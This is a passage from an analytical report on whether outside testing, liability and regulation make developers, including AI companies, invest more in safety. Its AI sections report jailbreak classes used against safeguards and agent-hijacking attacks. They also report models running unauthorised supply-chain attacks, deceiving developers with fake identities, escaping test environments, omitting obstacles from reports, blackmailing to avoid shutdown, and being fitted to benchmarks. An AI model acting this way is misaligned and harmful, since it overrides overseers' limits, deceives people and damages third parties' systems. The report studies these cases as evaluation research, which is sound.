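Both changes in hospitalisations are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while the changes in deaths are significant only at 10%. Rogers concludes that safety did not change systematically after the move from Class III to Class II, because the results vary between comparison groups. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler also described an earlier version of the results for this move as mixed and noisy. But the rise in hospitalisations is close to 3 in all three comparisons, though it is statistically significant in only one. Greater use of the devices could explain some or all of this rise. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to data on medical procedures, too few to work out the risk per use.

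The fall of 1.77 can exceed the starting level of 0.14 because it is measured relative to the matched devices, whose reports rose sharply after manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996. Reports rose for the reclassified devices too, but by less. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The growth of the database makes the size of this estimate doubtful, but two other measures support its direction. Reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell, and product recalls fell to about half the level of the matched devices, though only from about seven years after the change.

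Removing a safety review need not make devices more dangerous. Rogers' explanation is that the review had protected manufacturers in court. In the 1990s, a maker whose Class II device had passed FDA review could often use this as a defence against injury claims. Makers of Class I devices had no such defence, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. After the move to Class I, the chance that a device type had at least one new patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled. This is the closest any of the studies here comes to measuring safety investment directly.

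Large firms improved more than small ones, which also fits the explanation. A small firm can escape a very large award by going bankrupt, so extra liability gives it less reason to spend on safety than it gives a large firm. Similarly, in the screening model, removing a gate and the legal defence that came with it raised investment by the high-loss developer but not by the low-loss one. Rogers, however, finds that small firms improved too.

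In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. The makers of most of these had already lost the legal defence, so the move ended the review without changing their liability. Rogers finds no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or other life-threatening events, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years. The comparison suggests that liability produced the earlier gains. It also suggests that the Class II review did little for safety, which was the view of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body.

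The timing is one weakness in the explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the legal defence for Class II devices in 1996, and the main reclassifications took place in 1996 and 1998. So any matched devices that stayed in Class II were also becoming easier to sue over, which should have narrowed the difference between the groups. Liability may still be the main reason for the gains, but other differences between the 1990s and 2015 could account for some of them.

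Rogers also finds that lighter review was safer for older types of device. His estimates imply that the share of serious events among all reports rises if the FDA moves a type from Class III to Class II less than about 30 years after its introduction, and falls if it waits longer. For the move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. Both figures are rough because they come from fitting a straight line to varied results. A plausible explanation is that after decades of use, makers and regulators know how a device tends to fail, so they learn less from a review before sale.

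### Tests that cover only part of a product's use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, rates cars for crash safety but can't stop anyone from selling them. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Carmakers changed their designs, and many models began to earn the top rating of "good".

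IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did as well on the passenger side. Gardner Web's *IIHS May Add "Small Overlap" Crash Test for Passenger Side* reports that three of the others were rated "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". IIHS counted more than 1,600 front-seat passengers killed in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

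The stronger driver's side did protect drivers better, so carmakers were not gaming the test in the sense of raising a score without making anyone safer. They put their effort into what the test measured, as workers with several tasks do in Holmström and Milgrom's model. The engineers compared two sides of the same car, so the results don't show whether passengers were any worse protected than before 2012. Starting with the driver's side also made some sense because, as IIHS told Mays in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, the passenger seat is sometimes empty. IIHS also told Mays that it expected equal protection once carmakers redesigned a model from scratch.

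IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's highest award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. In the first passenger-side results for midsize cars, no car had a poor or marginal structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). These results are encouraging, but they cover midsize cars rather than small SUVs, and some of the cars may have had strong passenger sides before the ratings began.

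Testing one side of a car, chosen at random, is a cheaper way to cover both. Mays notes that IIHS does this in its roof-strength test, so carmakers have to reinforce both sides.

An older IIHS test shows both the benefits and the limits of a predictable test. When the institute began testing cars for side impacts in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating, and nearly all do now. A 2011 study of ten years of crashes found that when a car was hit on the driver's side, the driver was 70% less likely to die if the car had a good side rating than if it had a poor one. Some of that difference may reflect who buys which cars. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports how 20 small SUVs performed in a more severe version of the test. All 20 had good ratings in the original test, but their results in the new one varied widely. Carmakers had built them to do well in a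 crash of one particular severity, and many gave much less protection in a more severe one.

**Car emissions.** The European Union limits carbon dioxide emissions from carmakers' new cars, and for years it measured compliance in the laboratory. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared the laboratory results with drivers' actual fuel use, calculated from records of fuel-station visits. The two figures had been close before the policy. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, published under the same title, 2014 models used on average over 50% more fuel on the road than their laboratory results implied.

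Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the improvement since the policy began was false, meaning that for every 10 grams of carbon dioxide carmakers cut in the laboratory, they cut only about 3.5 on the road. The missing reductions came to about 30 million tons a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014, worth $1.2 billion a year at $40 per ton. A separate series in *Mind the Gap 2016* (2016), by the campaign group T&E, shows the same trend, with the gap between laboratory and road growing from 9% in 2001 to 28% in 2012 and 42% in 2015.

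These figures do not show what carmakers would have done without the limits. The remaining 35% of the improvement could be due to the policy, fuel prices or ordinary technical progress. The timing of the gap is good evidence of gaming, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether carmakers did less real work on efficiency because they could game the tests.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers benefit overall from gaming, even though the ratings mislead them. Gaming a test costs carmakers less than building a more efficient engine, and they pass on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh what buyers lose from wrong information. The damage is to the climate. Customers therefore can't be relied on to punish a firm for gaming when the harm falls on other people, as it would if an AI model helped someone attack a third party's computers.

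**Air monitoring.** Cities can also time their efforts to cut pollution to suit a test. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors of particle pollution run only once every six days, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. Eric Zou, in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), used daily satellite images and found that the air near these monitors was significantly dirtier on days they were off. The six-day cycle falls on different days of the week, so weekly patterns in traffic and work can't easily explain the difference.

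Zou found that the difference came from brief reductions on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local officials helped coordinate the reductions. The readings were accurate for the days the monitors ran, but they understated the pollution that people breathed the rest of the time.

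### How the test designs compare

| Test | What firms or cities could choose or predict | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pollution audits in Gujarat | Who the auditor was and what it earned | Bought false reports of compliance |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | The date of the audit, but not the auditor or the back-check | Cut pollution at the dirtiest plants |
| FDA review of Class II devices in the 1990s | That clearance would help in court | Probably did less to prevent injuries than they would have under full liability |
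| IIHS small overlap test | Which side of the car would hit the barrier | Strengthened that side first |
| EU laboratory emissions test | The whole test procedure | Improved laboratory results much more than road results |
| US air monitoring | The days on which monitors ran | Reduced pollution on those days |

The crash test and the emissions test were about equally predictable, but carmakers responded to the crash test with much more real improvement. A likely reason is that crash test results are harder to fake. A car survives a collision with a barrier only if its structure is strong, and that strength also protects people on the road. Carmakers have more ways to get a good figure in a laboratory emissions test without reducing emissions on the road. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, real improvement was the way to pass the crash test with the least effort, but it took a lot of effort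 to pass the emissions test that way. Evaluators of AI models could therefore tell developers a good deal about a test that is hard to fake, but should keep more of a test secret when it is easy to fake.

Surprise helped most when it applied to what firms wanted to control. Under both systems, Gujarat's factories knew in advance when the auditor would come and could have cleaned up for the day, as American cities did. The researchers surprised the auditors instead, because false reports were the main problem. Choosing the side at random in a roof test deals with uneven protection, and random monitoring days would deal with the problem Zou found. Each of these measures would have done little about the other two problems.

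Extending the IIHS rating to the passenger's side brought further improvements, but the institute took several years to find and close that gap in its test. Liability can in principle cover more hazards, since an injured person can sue over one that no evaluator thought to test. The medical device results suggest that a test can make safety worse if it catches few problems and passing it removes the threat of lawsuits. They don't show the same for a rigorous review. When the FDA moved devices out of Class III, which requires clinical evidence, the estimates suggest that hospitalisations, if anything, increased.

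### Applying the results to AI

A trial like the one in Gujarat would be very difficult to run on AI developers because there are so few of them. The Gujarat emissions estimate came from roughly 200 plants and had a standard error of 0.10 standard deviations. With the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would be about 0.57, nearly three times the effect Duflo and colleagues found. Researchers could get more comparisons by randomly choosing which of a developer's models, or which hazards, receive a surprise test. But a developer that learns something from a test of one model will probably apply it to the others, which would make the test's effect harder to measure.

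Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor depends on its client for work. This was also the central problem in Gujarat. Gujarat's central pool of money would be simple to copy. Random assignment of auditors would be harder, because Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to choose from and far fewer organisations can evaluate an advanced AI model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn how a client works, as they surely do in AI.

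In one respect, back-checks would work better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change between visits, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can disagree. With an AI model, a second evaluator could rerun the same test on a saved copy, and any large disagreement would need an explanation. The developer would have to keep the copy and give the second evaluator access to it, and evaluators would have to record their methods in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

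AI evaluators can write new questions for every model, so they could close a gap in their tests within months. Carmakers may sell the same design for years, and crash laboratories have to build new equipment for a new test. But the fall in medical device recalls became visible only after seven years, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. Rogers' case for lighter review depends on decades of experience with how a product fails. No advanced AI model has been in use long enough to provide that experience, so the benefits of deregulating old types of device are a poor argument for leaving new types of AI system untested.

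The link between the test and the harm is the hardest thing to carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, which is itself the harm, and researchers could compare side-impact ratings with ten years of road deaths. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models helping people attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Without one, a back-check can confirm that an evaluator reported a model's answers correctly, but not that those answers predict a catastrophe.

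Liability has a similar limit. For everyday harms such as bad medical advice, a leading AI developer resembles a large device maker, and the threat of a lawsuit should have some effect on how much it spends on safety. In a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, it would resemble a small device maker because it could not pay the full damages.

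## How AI developers have responded to outside testing

AI developers have fixed flaws that outside evaluators found, and in several cases have published what they changed. It is harder to tell whether the testing made them spend more on safety, because they might have found the same flaws themselves, and their largest safety measures of 2026 mostly followed accidents or internal tests.

### Repairs in 2025

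On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described its work with the American testing centre, then called CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the safeguards against biological misuse in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations for attempts to get harmful help. An attempt that gets past the safeguards is called a *jailbreak*, and a jailbreak that works for a wide range of harmful requests is called a *universal jailbreak*.

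| Tester | What the testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites | Fixed them within one business day |
| UK institute | More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers |
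| Government testers | Anthropic's classifiers passed requests that falsely claimed a human had reviewed them | Patched the flaw |
| Government testers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack |
| Government testers | Ciphers and swapped characters hid harmful requests | Improved detection |
| Government testers | Harmful text got through when split into innocent-looking pieces | Changed the filters |

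CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version already on sale. Its testers first thought two flaws they found were useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them, and the whole chain worked about half the time.

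OpenAI would almost certainly have fixed these flaws whoever reported them, since the repair took a day and a hijacked account could drive customers away. It is less clear that OpenAI would have found them soon on its own. The attack needed people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI models, and even they nearly dismissed it. So CAISI probably got the flaws fixed sooner. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's wider safety investment, because in the screening model a developer makes any repair that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if it has cut its earlier safety work.

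The British work involved much more effort on OpenAI's side. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked prototypes of the biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers, gave them versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails, and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Some of this work only served to make the testing possible, but the repairs to the safeguards were safety work in their own right.

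OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. If a developer trains and tests on the same attacks, the result will overstate its protection against new ones. But an effort just to pass the test is a poor explanation for OpenAI's work here, because the institute kept looking for new attacks. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one.

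OpenAI would probably have done much of this anyway, because it reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit and one of the outside groups, found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, but criticised the product's heavy dependence on monitoring as a possible single point of failure. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* argues that it was unclear how hard it would be to find more flaws after OpenAI had fixed those the testers found. A list of repaired flaws doesn't show this, so someone has to attack the repaired system to find out.

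Of Anthropic's repairs, the restructuring is the best evidence of extra investment in safety. A patch stops one attack and may do little more than help the developer pass the next test. In the restructuring, Anthropic rebuilt part of its defences to stop attacks that nobody had tried yet, and it says the testers' discovery prompted the change. Anthropic might have made the same change through its public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, but it values bounties for the number and variety of reports they bring in and specialist teams for finding subtler attacks.

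Government experts have also contributed to new safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and then used on real conversations. An AI company would struggle to develop nuclear expertise alone, so the agency's help probably added to Anthropic's own work instead of replacing it.

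These accounts come mostly from the developers, which chose the examples. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the American centre, credits the centre with "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the same posts. All four organisations benefit if their cooperation looks successful. Neither company says what the repairs cost or mentions any finding it decided to ignore.

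### How long safeguards hold out

UK AISI also measures how long its experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, including these two.

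This is among the best public evidence that at least some developers worked harder on safeguards. The improvement doesn't seem to be a by-product of models becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources companies put into them.

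The figures don't show why companies made the effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits cooperation between the institute and developers with fixing vulnerabilities before systems come into wide use. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers run many such tests themselves, so some of the added protection may not be a response to outside testing.

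The institute also does not name the two systems it compared. If they came from different companies, the 40-fold difference partly reflects one company's greater care. The institute found large differences even between very recent systems. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. Outside testing is therefore not enough to produce strong safeguards, at least when the tester cannot delay a release.

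Protection was also much weaker outside biology. This would follow from Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured tasks if outside testers concentrated on biology. The institute suggests a simpler reason, which is that a company can block dangerous biology requests without obstructing many legitimate users. A filter for hacking requests is harder to design because security engineers ask similar questions for good reasons. Both explanations could be true, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish between them.

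### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

The clearest bad result from an outside test in 2026 was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before its release, the British institute tested it in a simulation where it could attempt a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people install. These attacks were outside the scope of the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack 29.2% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

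The institute then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

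Help Net Security quotes no reply from OpenAI, and the dates make it hard to identify a response. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and the institute published these results on 28 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, already had sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. On 9 September, nearly three weeks before the institute published its results, OpenAI revised the card to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI may have known some of the institute's findings by then.

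The next model is a better place to look for a response. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In passages that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and testing, and tightened access to versions with fewer refusals. These measures fit the institute's suggestion, made after the Astra test, that sandboxing and monitoring might be necessary. But OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems by then, which gave the company an urgent reason to take the same measures.

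The new safeguards were also meant more to contain the model than to change its behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The institute could repeat its supply-chain simulation on each new model. A rate well below 29.2% with the classifiers still off would suggest that OpenAI had improved the model itself.

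Outside testers can also disagree, which makes their advice easier to discount. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. OpenAI decides which result counts when the tests are advisory, but tests that could block a release would need a rule for this.

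UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also covers the older GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for almost three months. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that each Astra model succeeded in every run it could finish, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended.

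OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate vetting to use its hacking functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. That is a fair point about the risk to the public, but OpenAI already had these safeguards, so the reply isn't evidence that the test led to any new spending.

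### Testers with days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send, so they can't run large tests before the release date.

Zero Energy shows how long a demanding test can take. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 15 hours per run, according to UNIAN, so 12 consecutive runs would take seven and a half days. The institute can shorten this by running several at once, but a tester with a single rate-limited connection may not be able to. At a median of $168 per successful run, the computing cost was only about $2,000. For an existing test like this one, a developer could relieve most of the time pressure by giving testers more access.

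Building new tests can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that somebody had asked his firm for a harder version of a popular hacking test, which would require unpublished vulnerabilities. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his firm would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Giving outside testers only brief access weakens both the test and the developer's incentive to invest in safety. A developer that expects a hurried test can reasonably expect to pass it. In the screening model, a test of 313 prompts missed 73% of unsafe systems and barely changed the developer's spending.

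Testers also depend on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation non-profit METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. Both sides know that an evaluator that publishes a damaging finding may get less time with the next model. The British institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for months in 2025, which shows that much deeper access is possible, but both companies could choose what to offer.

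The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The time for both fell together, which fits a race to release models better than it fits outside testing replacing OpenAI's own. If that replacement had been happening, internal testing should have shrunk as outside testing grew.

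Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes outside results as a substitute for its own tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it worked with the American and British institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs to add "an additional layer of validation" for important risks. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, since a company that dropped a test because a government was running it for free would be unlikely to say so. Substitution could also be gradual. A manager who knows that the British institute will look for biological jailbreaks might not hire another person to do so.

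### Accidents and internal tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations, because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet. These accidents came before most of the year's large safety measures.

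In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes further security work, including using AI models to search the company's systems for possible attack paths and continuing to spend on network isolation and access controls. Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers in August, one of the few safety measures that year for which anyone has given a staff number. Both companies had just learned what an uncontrolled agent could do from their own experience rather than from an outside evaluator.

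OpenAI then limited access to Astra's hacking capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, connects the change in launch strategy to the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI attributes it to the results of its own investigation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model built an attack that escaped from a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also says that Astra combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to take full control of it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, which calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company strengthened its protections accordingly.

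OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The British institute reported much the same failing in GPT-6 Astra on the same day. OpenAI may have taken the institute's results into account, but its own tests gave it enough reason to shelve the model.

In the screening model, a developer raises its estimate of its own loss, L, after an accident and invests more in safety with or without a gate. No outside evaluator could block Astra, so it is unsurprising that the accidents had a more visible effect than the tests.

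Accidents can also reduce outside testing. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations, behaviour it called "possible, sustained, and new". According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. UK AISI had turned on live internet access and switched off OpenAI's classifiers to measure what the models could do under conditions closer to a real attack. *Updates on AISI's work* lists security changes to its evaluations in October, so in this case a test led the evaluator to invest in safety. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external hacking evaluations.

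Anthropic weakened an important safety commitment in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Outside testing was expanding at the time. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that all five leading American developers had agreements with CAISI by May. Competition explains Anthropic's change better than crowding out does, though the timing could suggest crowding out. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the screening model, a developer in a race reasons the same way.

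### China's compulsory assessment

China comes closest to making release conditional on passing an evaluation. Since August 2023, its rules for generative AI have required a security assessment and filing (registration with the authorities) for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, issued by a Chinese standards committee in February 2024, sets out pass criteria. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The table gives the 2024 criteria for a model's answers.

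| Type of question | Minimum number in the question bank | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 safety risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test is clever because, without it, a company could do well on the second by making its model refuse anything that looked sensitive. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, the extra measurement removes a low-effort way to pass.

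A service can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, so the test can only detect common failures. The company also compiles the question banks and can carry out the assessment itself before the regulator examines the service. A model that refuses only 93% of the questions it should would reach 95% in about one in ten random samples of 300 questions. A company that drew three samples and reported the best would reach 95% more than a quarter of the time. The regulator's own questions make reporting the best sample less useful, because the company doesn't know what they are.

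The Financial Times reported in July 2024 on how companies prepared for testing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said it had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. It asked other companies what they had done, adjusted its model by guesswork and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Companies also removed problematic material from training data and built filters to catch sensitive questions and answers. A test that developers must pass before release evidently makes them spend money they otherwise wouldn't, since few would block discussion of Chinese politics for commercial reasons.

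Much of that money goes to the political control of speech, which appears among the 31 risks alongside discrimination, breaches of privacy and other harms. A filter that blocks a banned topic does what the regulator wants in ordinary use as well as in the test, so the regulator wouldn't count it as effort spent only on passing the test. But the filter doesn't stop an agent from attacking a computer network. The Chinese case therefore supports the claim that a gate can direct a developer's spending towards what the gate measures. It doesn't show how much developers invest in safety overall, and companies might otherwise have spent some of the same money on other hazards.

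### What a count of repairs can establish

The 2025 repairs show that OpenAI and Anthropic act on at least some outside findings, and that government experts found flaws the companies had not yet fixed. The repairs don't show whether total safety investment rose, because there are no spending figures or comparison group.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer's staff would find and fix 40 flaws in a new model, and an outside evaluator finds 12 others. If the developer keeps its full team, it fixes 52 flaws. If it cuts the team because it expects the evaluator's help, its staff might find only 28, for a total of 40 fixed. In both cases the developer can truthfully announce that it fixed 12 flaws found by the evaluator, but in the second case outside testing has saved the developer money without making the model safer.

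An auditor with access to internal records could tell these cases apart by counting the flaws that staff found before the evaluator received the model. The count would have to cover several models and allow for how many people were looking and how hard the flaws were to find. If it fell mainly for the hazards that the evaluator tests for, that would suggest crowding out, while a fall across all hazards would suggest another cause, such as a rush to release.

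## Fitting AI models to tests, and using them before the test

An evaluation's results depend partly on what the developer did before the test. A developer can train its model on questions like the evaluator's, submit whichever version performs best, or use the model inside the company before anyone outside has tested it. People often call all of this gaming, and they also use the word when a model behaves better because it recognises a test. But a developer doesn't choose whether its model will recognise a test the way it chooses what to train on, which version to submit and when to start using the model.

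*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes deception that people arrange from deception that comes from the system. In the past cases it reviews, people were usually responsible. For example, some smartphones contain software that speeds them up during common performance tests.

### Training on known questions

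The best-documented cases come from tests of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects, and a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden checks. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and tracks such skills as part of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce the human-written solution or exact details of the task for some problems, so all three had evidently seen some of the problems in training.

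This may not have been deliberate, because many developers train on the public code that the problems come from, but it still affects the scores. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden checks required details that weren't in the instructions. A model that remembers the original solution can pass such a check even when a better programmer that has never seen it might fail.

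Developers can also fit a model to a test on purpose. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, keeping the training budget fixed, the win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. The site, now called Arena, replied that the benchmark uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

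These are tests of capability, and a developer wants a high score on them because it attracts customers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a high score suggests that the model is dangerous, so a developer that wanted to pass would have no reason to train on the questions. Accidental exposure to them would make its model look more dangerous than it is. Tests of behaviour and safeguards are a closer parallel, because the developer wants the model to refuse or behave well. The programming and voting results show that developers can fit a model to a test and often have a commercial reason to do so, but not that anyone has gamed a safety test.

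There is less evidence about safety tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten public safety filters all did worse on new prompts than on published ones, by up to 57 percentage points. The new prompts were also subtler, so earlier exposure to the published prompts is only one possible cause.

Anthropic has published more direct evidence about one of its own tests, which puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some Claude 4 models did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first tried to correct this by training on tens of thousands of similar dilemmas. The table gives results from the paper's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three kinds of misbehaviour. A token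 is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

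Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test nearly eliminated the misbehaviour that the test measured, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated checks. Anthropic used such dilemmas in training its released models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model.

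Anthropic was trying to fix the behaviour, and no outside body's decision depended on the result. Even so, the training had much the same effect as effort spent on passing a test. A company under pressure to pass an outside test could easily do the same thing and believe it was improving safety.

The last row of the table is more encouraging. Training the model to give users good advice looked nothing like the test, but it worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Real improvement can therefore sometimes take less effort than fitting the model to the test, and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory developers choose it only if it does. But the token counts don't include the research needed to discover the method. Anthropic began with the similar dilemmas because they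 were the obvious first step, and a developer close to a release date might stop there.

### Choosing which version to test

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The site let developers see the scores of private versions without publishing those scores, so a developer could try many versions and release the one that scored best.

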